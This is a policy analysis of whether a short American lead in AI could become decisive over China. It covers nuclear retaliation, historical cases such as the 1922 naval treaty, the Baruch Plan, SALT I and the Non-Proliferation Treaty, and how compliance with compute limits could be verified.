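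Large improvements to one part of the work can also have small effects overall. In 2025, Google DeepMind said its AlphaEvolve system had made an important piece of the training software for its Gemini model 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. Researchers' impressions of how much AI speeds up their work are also unreliable. In a trial that year by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Models have improved greatly since then, so the trial no longer indicates how useful they are, but it still suggests that companies should time the work as well as ask their staff.

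AI plainly helps with AI research. But to turn a seven-month lead into two years of progress, research would have to go 3.4 times as fast, and the index results do not suggest that American research as a whole has sped up nearly that much. Such a speed-up might not show in the index immediately, because companies need time to train and release the models that faster research makes possible.

### From capability to power

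Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, assumes AGI exists and examines what it would do for the United States or China. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because the state that had it would still need to find valuable tasks it could do more cheaply than the alternatives. He identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power, each of which could help or harm the state that got it first.

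| Mechanism | How it could help | How it could disappoint or do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and productive capacity | Cheaper research and production pay for a stronger military | Firms adopt AGI slowly, or a rival's firms adopt it faster |
| Influence over the information environment | People abroad rely on the leader's models for news and advice | A rival's cheaper open models reach more people |
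| New military capabilities | Better cyber tools, sensors and planning | The armed forces cannot approve or build the systems in time |
| Large-scale misalignment or loss of control | A careless rival suffers most of the damage | The leader uses AGI most widely and suffers most of it |
| Downstream political effects | Prosperity strengthens the government at home and abroad | Job losses divide the country |

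Jackson, who works at RAND, divides the competition into five races, and winning one does not guarantee winning the others. States compete to develop AGI, adopt AI across their economies, dominate the global AI market, and use AI for military and intelligence purposes. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which they try to avoid.

Jackson expects accidents to be a normal part of using AI, because people will connect fast, unpredictable systems to complicated infrastructure. A country's net gain from AI is therefore the benefit left after subtracting the damage from accidents. Suppose AI is worth 100 units a year to each of two countries. The leader starts seven months earlier but loses 40 units a year to accidents, while the more careful follower loses 20. The follower's total net gain overtakes the leader's about 28 months after the leader started. The follower can catch up this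 way only if the leader does not use its head start to weaken the follower, and a government that fears permanent inferiority expects the leader to do so.

Armed forces may be too slow to use a short lead. Graylin says the Pentagon can take more than 12 months to approve a model for classified work, and cites reports that it planned its recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old version of Claude. If the United States had a seven-month technical lead but took 12 months to approve a model, China could have equivalent AI in service first by approving its own in less than five months. Graylin believes China's process is much quicker but gives little evidence. But intelligence agencies may be able to use a hacking model long before an army could put it into weapons.

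Ferguson thinks that, nuclear weapons aside, military power will depend on drone manufacturing as well as AI, training data and the ability to use them well. Ukraine expected to produce about ten million drones in 2026, and he puts Chinese manufacturers' output at 8 to 15 million. The Pentagon was aiming to make 300,000 by 2027. Ferguson argues that the United States failed against Iran because its forces were obsolete, even though it had the world's leading AI industry. His reading of the war is open to dispute, but the production figures suggest that China could field far more AI-guided weapons than the United States even if its models were behind. He also thinks AI favours large countries over small ones, so countries without the industry to exploit AI may not gain the advantage of using it widely.

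If China reached AGI first, Stokes would have the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology. He also recommends an exercise beforehand to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from getting there first. The advice to steal assumes a country could still recover after coming second, so it fits badly with the idea that the first AGI would settle the contest for good. Stealing would not help if China's system could keep intruders out or improve faster than Americans could copy it.

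### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

A nuclear-armed state can threaten terrible damage however far behind it is in AI. To overcome that threat, the leading state in AI would have to destroy the weapons before launch, shoot them down in flight or prevent commanders from giving the order. Graylin argues that even an AI attack that disabled China's infrastructure would bring a swift and devastating response.

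A leader that could stop nearly all of a follower's nuclear weapons might still be hit. Suppose the follower has 100 weapons, and the leader has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one before launch and a 90 per cent chance of intercepting each one that survives. The chance that at least one gets through is still 39 per cent. To bring this down to 1 per cent, the leader would have to raise both success rates to 99 per cent. The follower could respond by building more weapons. With 300 weapons and the leader's original success rates, the chance rises to 78 per cent.

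The calculation assumes that each weapon survives or is destroyed independently of the others, which could make the result wrong in either direction. A new way of detecting submarines might expose all of them at once, and one mistake in the attacker's software might spare dozens of missiles. The attacker could not rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy, so it would have to trust its AI's prediction that everything would work the first time.

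Experts disagree about whether better technology helps the attacker or the defender. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that more accurate weapons and better sensors have already made nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. Edward Geist of RAND, in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), argues that AI can also help a defender deceive enemy sensors. Fearon doubts that AGI would let a state reliably disarm a well-prepared enemy, which is consistent with Geist's argument.

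The time needed to deploy new equipment also favours the follower. An AI system might design an excellent sensor in a day, but the leader would still have to build thousands of them, place them in the oceans and connect them to weapons. A seven-month lead is short for such a programme. Even ten years' worth of software progress would not produce the equipment by itself. AI would also have to speed up manufacturing and testing, and the leader would have to finish before the follower noticed and adapted.

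A lead of the present size therefore seems unlikely to make a successful disarming strike possible. But a weaker state might believe such a strike possible and prepare to launch its missiles at the first warning of attack, which would increase the danger of war by mistake. The leading state could also gain a great deal without overcoming nuclear deterrence, for instance by controlling the weaker state's access to trade or winning a limited conventional war. States without nuclear weapons or a reliable protector would be even more vulnerable.

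### What would settle the dispute

The clearest evidence about whether the lead will last would be the time Chinese developers take to match each new American model on private tests. If they match Mythos around March 2027 and its successors after similar or shorter delays, the lead is roughly constant or shrinking. A delay that grew from 11 months to 18 and then 30 would be strong evidence that the leaders were becoming too far ahead to catch. Testers would need to include models that companies keep for internal use, because a leader whose research had become self-reinforcing might stop releasing its best ones.

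Stopping distillation would show how much Chinese progress depends on copying. If American companies blocked most distillation and the gap settled near nine months, Chinese developers could evidently do much of the work themselves. A rise to 13 months or more would suggest that they rely heavily on American models, though tighter chip controls could also widen the gap.

Companies could measure self-reinforcement by giving similar research projects to teams with and without their latest AI, allowing both the same computing power, and comparing how long they take to produce equally good results. If the AI made research 1.5 times as fast overall, a seven-month lead would equal less than a year of progress at the ordinary pace. If it made research five times as fast, the same lead would equal almost three years, and outsiders would then need to know whether Chinese teams could achieve the same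 speed-up.

Economists could look for unusual productivity growth in the countries that use AI most and compare it with growth in the countries that invent AI. Military analysts could track how long each country takes to put a new model into service and how many weapons the country can build around that model.

Evidence about nuclear retaliation would be harder to get, because a government that had learned to track enemy submarines would keep quiet about it. Analysts would have to infer that ability from how nuclear states responded, such as by building many more warheads, moving their missiles more often or preparing to launch on warning. Even then, they could not tell whether those states had discovered a real weakness or only feared one.

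## Whether states have accepted inferior positions before

Capable states have agreed several times to hold a smaller share of an important weapon. Japan did so in 1922, the United States in 1972, and most of the world under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though the Soviet Union refused in 1946. These agreements are evidence against the claim that no rational state accepts permanent inferiority. The strength of that evidence depends on how inferior these states really were and whether they could change their minds later.

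### Japan and the naval ratio of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships at great expense. Amid tension over China and fear of a naval arms race, Washington called a conference in November 1921 (National WWII Museum, *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*). The resulting treaty capped capital ships, essentially battleships and battlecruisers, at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 tons for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3 (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). It also limited Japan to three-fifths of the American tonnage in aircraft carriers, 81,000 tons against 135,000.

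Japan's naval staff had wanted 70 per cent of the American total. They believed that a fleet crossing an ocean to attack needed to be about 50 per cent larger than the defender's. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 43 per cent larger than Japan's, and at 60 per cent it would be 67 per cent larger. By the staff's reckoning, accepting 60 per cent meant that Japan would probably lose a war it might have won at 70 per cent.

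The treaty partly offset Japan's disadvantage in battleships by freezing fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific. The United States could not strengthen Guam, the Philippines or the Aleutians, though it could still build in Hawaii. Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong, and Japan accepted the same restriction on Formosa, the Kuriles and several other island groups. An American fleet sent against Japan would therefore have to fight thousands of miles from a well-equipped base. If fewer than three-fifths of the American battleships could get there and keep fighting, Japan would have the larger force in the area.

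Japan also had a poor alternative to accepting the limit. Its navy took about a third of the national budget, and the American economy was many times larger. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, judged that an unrestricted race would leave Japan with less than 60 per cent of American naval strength. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that he had permission to settle at 60 per cent, so the American negotiators did not need to offer more.

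Japan got no strong guarantee in return, and it lost an existing one when a separate agreement among the United States, Britain, Japan and France ended the Anglo-Japanese alliance of 1911. *Directory and Chronicle 1922* (1922) prints the agreement's terms, under which the four powers would consult each other in a crisis. But Japan could leave the naval treaty, which ran until the end of 1936 and which any member could end for everyone by giving two years' notice.

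The limits on battleships held for the full term. In 1930 the three navies extended limits to smaller warships. Japan got roughly 70 per cent overall and equality in submarines. The three navies also agreed not to start replacement battleships before 1937, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Japanese Prime Minister Hamaguchi overruled his naval staff to sign. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year. The army then seized Manchuria, and officers who hated the treaties gained control of the navy.

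Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would terminate the Washington Naval Treaty, and walked out of talks in London in January 1936, after the other powers refused it an equal limit on its navy. The preamble to the treaty that followed, reproduced by NavWeaps as *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, names only the United States, France and Britain as parties.

Japan's position at sea had not worsened in the meantime. Congress did not authorise building up to the American limits until 1934, so the real gap had often been smaller than the treaty allowed. But Japan's leaders and their aims had changed. Katō had seen the ratio as the best terms a poorer country could get, while his successors saw it as an insult and an obstacle to expansion in China.

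Japan attacked the United States in 1941. By then Congress had ordered an enormous expansion of the American fleet, and Japanese planners expected their own to fall from about 70 per cent of its size that year to about 30 per cent in 1944. The American oil embargo and the war in China also drove the decision. Still, Japan had tolerated a fixed 60 per cent under treaty and went to war when it expected to have half that. A state can find it easier to accept a limit that keeps it behind than to fall further behind without one.

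### The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards. In his speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he offered to end American bomb production and dispose of existing bombs, but only once the control system was working. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator.

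The order of the steps in the Baruch Plan was the problem for Moscow. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history written with AI in mind, notes that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States gave up little in the early stages. Washington could have learned where the Soviet uranium was, then abandoned the plan and kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, said at the time that the Soviet Union could bargain only with the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits, and that his own government wanted it to reveal both before deciding whether to continue.

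In principle, the finished system would have been more equal. Baruch wanted the authority's plants and stockpiles distributed around the world, and he estimated that a country which seized a plant could build a bomb within 12 months. The Soviet Union might have ended up about as close to a bomb as anyone else. But for several years before that, only Americans would have known how to make one, and the Soviet Union would have had to stop trying to learn how.

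Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that shifted the risk of moving first from the Soviet Union to the United States. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and the Security Council veto would stay. The United States would have lost its bombs long before it could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building any.

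On 30 December 1946, the UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a press report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history, describes it as dead by early 1947. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. By then the American stockpile had grown from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100.

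The evidence is mixed on whether fear of inferiority killed the Baruch Plan. Gromyko supported that explanation forty years later, when he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb and that Stalin thought Truman would never give his up either. But Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and in November 1946 he approved a Soviet call for permanent international inspection under the Security Council. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, based on Stalin's papers, cautions that his approval does not mean he thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

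Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. Stalin would not tolerate foreign inspectors, the two governments were already quarrelling over Europe and Iran, and many American officials did not want to lose the bomb. Some of those officials were also far too confident that the American lead would last. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that the scientists Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that it would last three or four years at most. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart in 1948.

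The Soviet Union lived with nuclear inferiority for four years, but refused to promise that it would stop trying to catch up. In the meantime it relied on its large army in Europe, and neither attacked the United States nor surrendered to it.

### The unequal missile freeze of 1972

The Interim Agreement of May 1972, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), set lower limits on missiles and submarines for the United States than for the Soviet Union. It did not cover bombers. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists the limits.

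| Weapon | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for long-range land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Missile tubes on submarines, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Missile tubes on submarines, if older launchers were retired | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |
| Long-range bombers, not limited | About 450 | Fewer than 195 |

Adding the silos to the starting level of submarine tubes gives 1,710 American launchers and 2,358 Soviet ones, a Soviet advantage of 38 per cent. But many American missiles carried several warheads that could each hit a different target, a capability no Soviet missile yet had. The United States also had roughly twice as many strategic warheads and more than twice as many bombers. The Soviet bomber figure in the table is an upper limit, because it comes from an American intelligence estimate, published by The Black Vault, that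 counts 195 bombers and tankers together.

The freeze also kept the Soviet Union from building more submarines but blocked almost nothing the United States had planned. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), which makes the American case for the deal, says Soviet shipyards were producing eight or nine missile submarines a year. Without a limit, the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years, compared with the 62 it accepted. The next American submarine could not have been ready before 1978.

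Critics said supporters made the agreement look better than it was by comparing its limits with what might have happened in five years' time rather than with the levels when the talks began (testimony in an archive of the National Institute for Public Policy, 2022). Both comparisons are legitimate, the first for judging whether signing was better than not signing and the second for measuring how much ground the United States had already lost.

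The Soviet government did not think it had won either, so both sides could see the *Interim Agreement* (1972) as a concession. The Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, pointed out that America's allies also had missile submarines and that the Soviet Union had no equivalent of American submarine bases overseas. In a statement attached to the agreement, he said the higher Soviet numbers only partly compensated for this imbalance. The Americans rejected his reasoning.

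The United States kept several ways out. The agreement lasted only five years, and either side could withdraw on six months' notice if its supreme interests were in danger. The American delegation added that failing to reach a fuller agreement within those five years could justify leaving the treaty on missile defences signed the same day. The Department of State called the agreement "limited in scope and time" when recommending it to President Nixon.

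In September 1972, Congress approved the SALT I Interim Agreement, which set lower missile limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. Senator Henry Jackson secured an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with lower limits. *Public Law 92-448* (1972), which contains the approval and the amendment, also endorsed a passage from a declaration by Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that based peaceful relations on "the principle of equality".

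American negotiators tried for a while to offset one inequality with another, so that the Soviet Union would have more launchers and the United States more multiple-warhead missiles. According to a Ford Library transcript, an official told reporters at the Vladivostok summit that the two sides had found it very hard to agree how many launchers were worth how many multiple-warhead missiles. The Soviet Union was about to deploy multiple warheads of its own, so the American lead was becoming less useful as compensation.

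President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal limits in November 1974. Under the agreement, which was meant to last until 1985, each side could have 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The SALT II treaty of 1979 kept these totals. The Senate never approved it, but both governments observed it until the United States abandoned its limits in 1986, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

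SALT I is weak evidence about whether a state will accept strategic inferiority, because the United States was not strategically inferior. Its submarines could have destroyed the Soviet Union in retaliation regardless of which side had more land-based missile launchers. The episode is better evidence about domestic politics, because a senator could quote the launcher counts (1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet) on television much faster than anyone could explain why warheads and bombers also mattered.

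### Nuclear inequality without an end date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the closest states have come to accepting permanent inferiority. It recognises as nuclear powers the five states that had tested a device before 1967, which are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. More than 180 others have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check their nuclear facilities. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers commit to negotiating disarmament in good faith. The treaty was to last 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

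Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no realistic prospect of building a bomb, so their signatures are weak evidence that states will accept inferiority. The industrial countries that could have built one are better evidence. West Germany signed in 1969 and Japan in 1970, and both took about six years to ratify. Both relied on an American promise to defend them. South Korea and Taiwan had secret weapons programmes, and gave them up after Washington made clear that its support was at risk. A security guarantee can persuade a state to accept inferiority, and so can the threat of withdrawing it.

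Sweden is a harder case for the strong claim. It was neutral, lay close to the Soviet Union and had spent two decades studying a nuclear bomb of its own, yet it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Swedish planners had come to think that a small arsenal would make their country a target, and they quietly expected American help in a war, though they had no formal guarantee of it.

India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, Indian diplomats sought a security guarantee from the nuclear powers but did not get one they trusted. Indian governments also objected in principle to a treaty that let only five countries keep nuclear weapons. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, calling the test peaceful, and tested weapons in 1998. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out of the treaty.

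Japan and India could both have built a bomb, both had tense relations with a newly nuclear China, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered them the same terms. Japan accepted those terms and India refused. Japan had an American alliance and India had no equivalent, but the alliance does not fully explain Japan's choice, because Japanese voters' horror of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima and Nagasaki also mattered.

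North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, then lost its Soviet protector and faced a much stronger United States that it regarded as an enemy. It withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022, which gave other governments a reason to distrust mere assurances.

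Most members probably did not stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because of its disarmament promise. The United States and the Soviet Union cited that promise in the preamble to the Interim Agreement, then kept adding warheads for more than a decade. The world total peaked at around 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, puts the total at about 12,300 today and says it is rising, mainly because of China. Non-nuclear members have complained repeatedly at conferences, but only one has left.

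Leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is fairly easy on paper, since a member can withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. Japan also has the reactors, plutonium and engineers to build a bomb fairly quickly if it chose to. So its nuclear inferiority has no end date, but it is not permanent in the sense of being irreversible.

### Why so few states balanced against the United States

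The Soviet collapse in 1991 left every other state much weaker than the United States, a position they had not agreed to. Many realists expected them to respond by building up their forces or forming alliances against the United States. Christopher Layne predicted in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993) that new great powers would emerge between 2000 and 2010. Kenneth Waltz also expected a new balance of power, though he declined to say when.

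William Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) gives the best-known reason to doubt that states will always resist inferiority. He argued that the American lead was so large that trying to balance it would be expensive and futile. If the United States had a strength of 50 and the next four powers had 15, 12, 10 and 8, all four together would still fall short, and each would have to trust the other three. Geography made balancing harder still, because Russia, China, Japan and Germany lie near other strong states. Any of them that armed heavily would frighten its neighbours long before it could match the United States, an ocean away.

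Other scholars put more weight on American behaviour. Stephen Walt has long argued that states balance against threats rather than power, and a distant country with little interest in taking their territory threatens them less than a neighbour would. John Ikenberry pointed to the alliances and institutions through which the United States had made its conduct more predictable. Nuclear weapons also made American superiority easier to accept, since Russia and China could deter an invasion without matching the American armed forces.

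Robert Pape replied in *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005) that states were resisting by less direct means. France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion of Iraq at the United Nations, and Turkey refused to let American troops attack from its territory. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth answered in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (2005) that this was ordinary diplomacy. Turkey, for instance, had its own reasons to fear a war next door. If every disagreement with the strongest state counts as balancing, no evidence could disprove the theory that states balance.

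China's later conduct fits Waltz's theory better. Its military spending has grown many times over since the 1990s, and by Pentagon estimates its nuclear warheads increased from a little over 200 in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. China balanced only as it acquired the means, and it did not wait for an attack. Wohlforth can fairly say that the American lead lasted much longer than his critics expected, though they can reply that it did not lead China to accept second place.

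### Which form of the claim survives

The table compares the cases on five factors that might explain why a state accepted or refused an inferior position. "Guarantee" means any protection against the stronger side, including a state's own weapons.

| Case | Guarantee | Reversibility | Compensation | Ability to resist | Domestic politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan accepted, 1922 | Weak, a promise to consult | Two years' notice, from the end of 1934 | Freeze on Pacific bases | Could build, but expected to fall further behind | Navy divided, opponents won in the 1930s |
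| Soviet Union refused, 1946 | None it trusted | Poor, since it would reveal its secrets first | Share in an international authority | High, with a bomb programme under way | One ruler, hostile to inspectors |
| United States accepted, 1972 | Its own retaliatory force | Five-year limit, six months' notice | Lead in warheads and bombers | High | Senate demanded equality next time |
| Japan and West Germany joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | American alliance | Three months' notice | Civilian technology, disarmament promise | High | Slow ratification, many voters against the bomb |
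| India refused the Non-Proliferation Treaty | None it trusted | The same | The same | High | Broad objection to unequal rules |
| Most states did not balance after 1991 | Alliance, nuclear weapons or distance | Open but slow | Trade and protection | Low for each state alone | Little wish to pay for arms |

Every negotiation offered compensation, including those that failed, so compensation was not enough by itself. A right to leave was not enough either, since India could have had the same one as Japan and still refused. The clearest difference between the states that accepted and those that refused was their security. The United States in 1972 and the allies that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not think the unequal terms endangered their survival. The Soviet Union and India had no protection they trusted, and both were able to build a bomb. Japan in 1922 had only a weak guarantee,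 and accepted largely because it expected to do worse in an arms race.

The claim that states will not accept permanent strategic inferiority is false if it covers all states. Canada has been unable to match the United States for well over a century and has not made ruinous efforts to do so. A defender could restrict the claim to states with the means to resist, but Sweden was able to develop nuclear weapons and still signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The defender could still reply that Sweden was free to leave the treaty, so its inferiority was never permanent.

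None of the capable states in these cases agreed to give up its chance of ever catching up, so there is no direct historical evidence of what a near-equal would do if it expected an irreversible defeat. The Soviet refusal of 1946 suggests that such a state would be very reluctant to agree to one. The evidence does support the weaker claim that states usually refuse inferiority when they can resist and have no guarantee they trust. Japan's case shows that a state may still accept inferiority if resisting would leave it even further behind.

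Even the weaker claim calls for caution. With only six rows and five explanations, a reader can easily find the pattern they expect. The cases also overlap, because the same governments appear in several of them and most concern nuclear weapons, whose effects everyone could see after Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the whole early nuclear period is in some respects a single observation, which one shock could have changed.

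Historians write more about negotiations than about cases where none took place, such as when a government accepts second place without a treaty, or when the leading state expects a refusal and never makes an offer. A sample of famous negotiations therefore misses the states most willing to accept inferiority and those least willing. A better test would start from every occasion on which one state was rapidly falling behind another, then count how often it signed a treaty accepting limits, built up its arms, attacked or did nothing. Researchers would have to define "falling behind" before looking at what happened next.

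### How writers on AI use these precedents

Ferguson, a historian at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, compares the present American lead in AI with the atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. He notes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, yet argues that China needs to negotiate now because it is behind and vulnerable. His own example suggests that China would not take this advice, though it may be good. Japan is the better precedent for a weaker power bargaining early, as it did in 1922, when it got a freeze on American bases as part of the deal.

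Ferguson also fears that China may strike first, perhaps by taking control of the waters around Taiwan and therefore its chip factories. For four years, the Soviet Union faced a rival with a far more obvious weapon and did not strike. Ferguson credits the restraint of Truman's government and sees less restraint in Washington today. That could be part of the explanation, but so could Stalin's belief that he would soon have his own bomb. If China expects to match American models within months, it has a similar reason to wait.

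Ferguson also wants the United States and China to use their joint dominance to create a non-proliferation regime for models as capable as Claude Mythos. The original regime stopped other countries from getting the bomb, but the two superpowers remained free to race each other and did. A similar arrangement for AI might keep dangerous models from third countries without settling anything between Washington and Beijing. It would also need to control an ingredient as hard to obtain as plutonium, but he cites Anthropic's estimate that other models, including open ones, would match Mythos within six to 18 months.

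Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose any AI treaty, cite Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty to argue that China would cheat. The victors of the First World War imposed that treaty on a defeated country, so Germany's evasion shows little about agreements that states choose. Japan's record suggests another danger, that a state will withdraw lawfully, which better inspection would not prevent. Some of Japan's cruisers exceeded the permitted weight, but it kept to the battleship limits and ended them lawfully, with the full two years' notice.

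Hendrycks and colleagues have stronger evidence for expecting superpowers to refuse a large disadvantage, since the Soviet Union would not sign an agreement to stay behind. But the Soviets spied on the American bomb project and copied it, which is much better evidence that states will steal and imitate than that they will sabotage.

Zaidi and Dafoe are more cautious than most, and list many ways AI differs from early nuclear technology. The most important here is that nuclear weapons stop adding much security once a state can be sure of retaliating. China accepted having a few hundred warheads for decades while the United States had thousands, because a few hundred were enough to deter an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI capability would stop being useful.

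If no level of AI capability is enough to keep a state secure when its rival has more, governments would be less willing to accept inferiority in AI than they were in nuclear weapons. A state with half as many missiles could still destroy its enemy, but a state with much weaker AI might be unable to protect its networks at all. India and North Korea could still fall back on their nuclear weapons, unless AI could disarm them. Japan, which accepted inferior terms in 1922 and 1970, would still depend on an ally.

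## Whether limits can avoid fixing one side in second place

A freeze on AI preserves the gap between the leader and the follower, while an equal ceiling set above the follower's level lets the follower close it. Whether both states would sign also depends on what inspectors may see, how a state can withdraw, and what the leader offers in return.

### Four rules for the same gap

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 60. Each state will compare a rule with what it expects to happen without one, so the table uses two forecasts. In the first, the leader's compute doubles every year while the follower's grows by 50%, so the leader pulls further ahead. In the second, the growth rates are reversed and the follower overtakes the leader.

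| Rule | Leader and follower after two years, if the leader would pull ahead | The same, if the follower would overtake |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 400 and 135 | 225 and 240 |
| Freeze at current levels | 100 and 60 | 100 and 60 |
| Common ceiling of 100 | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 |
| Fixed ratio of 5 to 3 | 225 and 135 | 225 and 135 |
| Ban on one dangerous activity | 400 and 135, without that activity | 225 and 240, without that activity |

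A freeze benefits whichever state expects to lose ground. A follower that has 60 per cent of the leader's compute but expects to fall to a third would gain from a freeze, so the leader would refuse. If the follower expected to overtake the leader, the leader would gain and the follower would refuse. The best reply to either state's objection is that a freeze spares both the dangers of a race, but this will persuade only a government that takes those dangers seriously.

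A common ceiling of 100 lets the follower catch up in nine to 15 months. A leader would object most strongly if it expected to pull further ahead, but might accept a tie if it expected to fall behind. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that developers would keep improving their data and algorithms under a compute limit. A leader with better methods could therefore stay ahead for some time, even with equal compute. The follower might complain, but it would at least have enough chips to compete.

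A fixed ratio, like the one Japan accepted against the United States in 1922, lets both states grow, so it does little to prevent loss of control. The follower would object that it can never catch up, and a fast-growing leader would object to waiting for a slower rival. Negotiators could answer both objections by letting the ratio rise on a schedule, perhaps from 60 to 80 per cent over five years, so that the follower narrows the gap while the leader stays ahead.

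A ban on one activity, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human supervision, leaves both states' compute unchanged. It should therefore cause the least argument over rank, unless the leader is relying on that activity to pull away or the follower is relying on it to catch up. The best reply to either state is that the activity could harm the state that carries it out. But such a ban is hard to verify, because what people do with chips is much harder to count and cap than the chips themselves.

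### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals often refuse arms agreements because inspectors may learn things that would help an enemy. They refuse even though agreeing not to arm could save them a great deal of money, and each could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. For an agreement to hold, inspection must catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

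In a simplified version of their model, which leaves out the discount on future gains, cheating does not pay when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by having an agreement, which is also the most the agreement can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much more the cheater gets from succeeding than from being caught, and k is the cost of trying.

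Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10 and k is 1. Inspectors must then catch at least 44 per cent of attempts if success is worth 60, and at least 78 per cent if it is worth 90. If any inspection able to catch more than 60 per cent would reveal too many secrets, the states can agree when success is worth 60 but not when it is worth 90. A government will therefore demand more intrusive inspections if it expects superintelligence to be more decisive.

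Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, rivals could always find an agreement that both preferred, however great the temptation to cheat. For AI, better inspection tools may therefore do more to make an agreement possible than better relations between the two governments.

In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anytime and anywhere, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories on the same terms. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987 after narrowing the inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

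AI datacentres pose a similar problem. One building may hold a company's best model, its customers' data and work for the armed forces. The leading state would object that an inspector who can read a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can also copy them, which could end its lead within hours. The trailing state would object that inspectors might learn how far behind it is and which power lines a saboteur should target. The best answer to both objections is to build instruments that, like the missile sensor, report only whether a state has broken the rule.

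An outside body could also inspect both countries and publish only its verdict, if both trusted it to be impartial and discreet. Political timing may matter too. In a book on arms control, Vaynman argues that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can lead rivals to an agreement, and that states that had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on intensive inspection.

### What inspectors can check

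Recent research suggests that inspectors could check hardware fairly well, but would have much more trouble with software and hidden sites.

| What the agreement limits | What inspectors could do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Track new chips from the few factories that make them | Chips already sold to unknown owners |
| Large datacentres | Find them by satellite and measure their power use | Sites below about 10 megawatts |
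| Training runs at declared sites | Visit, measure power and network traffic, repeat part of the work | Runs split across several sites |
| Dangerous abilities of a model | Test the model | No test that all experts accept |
| Algorithms | Interview staff and rely on whistleblowers | A new method can leave no physical trace |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that an agreement could control declared sites, because inspectors could cut the power as a last resort. They think it could also control new chips, because production depends on a few companies. ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the chips, and three firms supply the special memory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether these controls are technically possible, not whether governments or companies would accept them.

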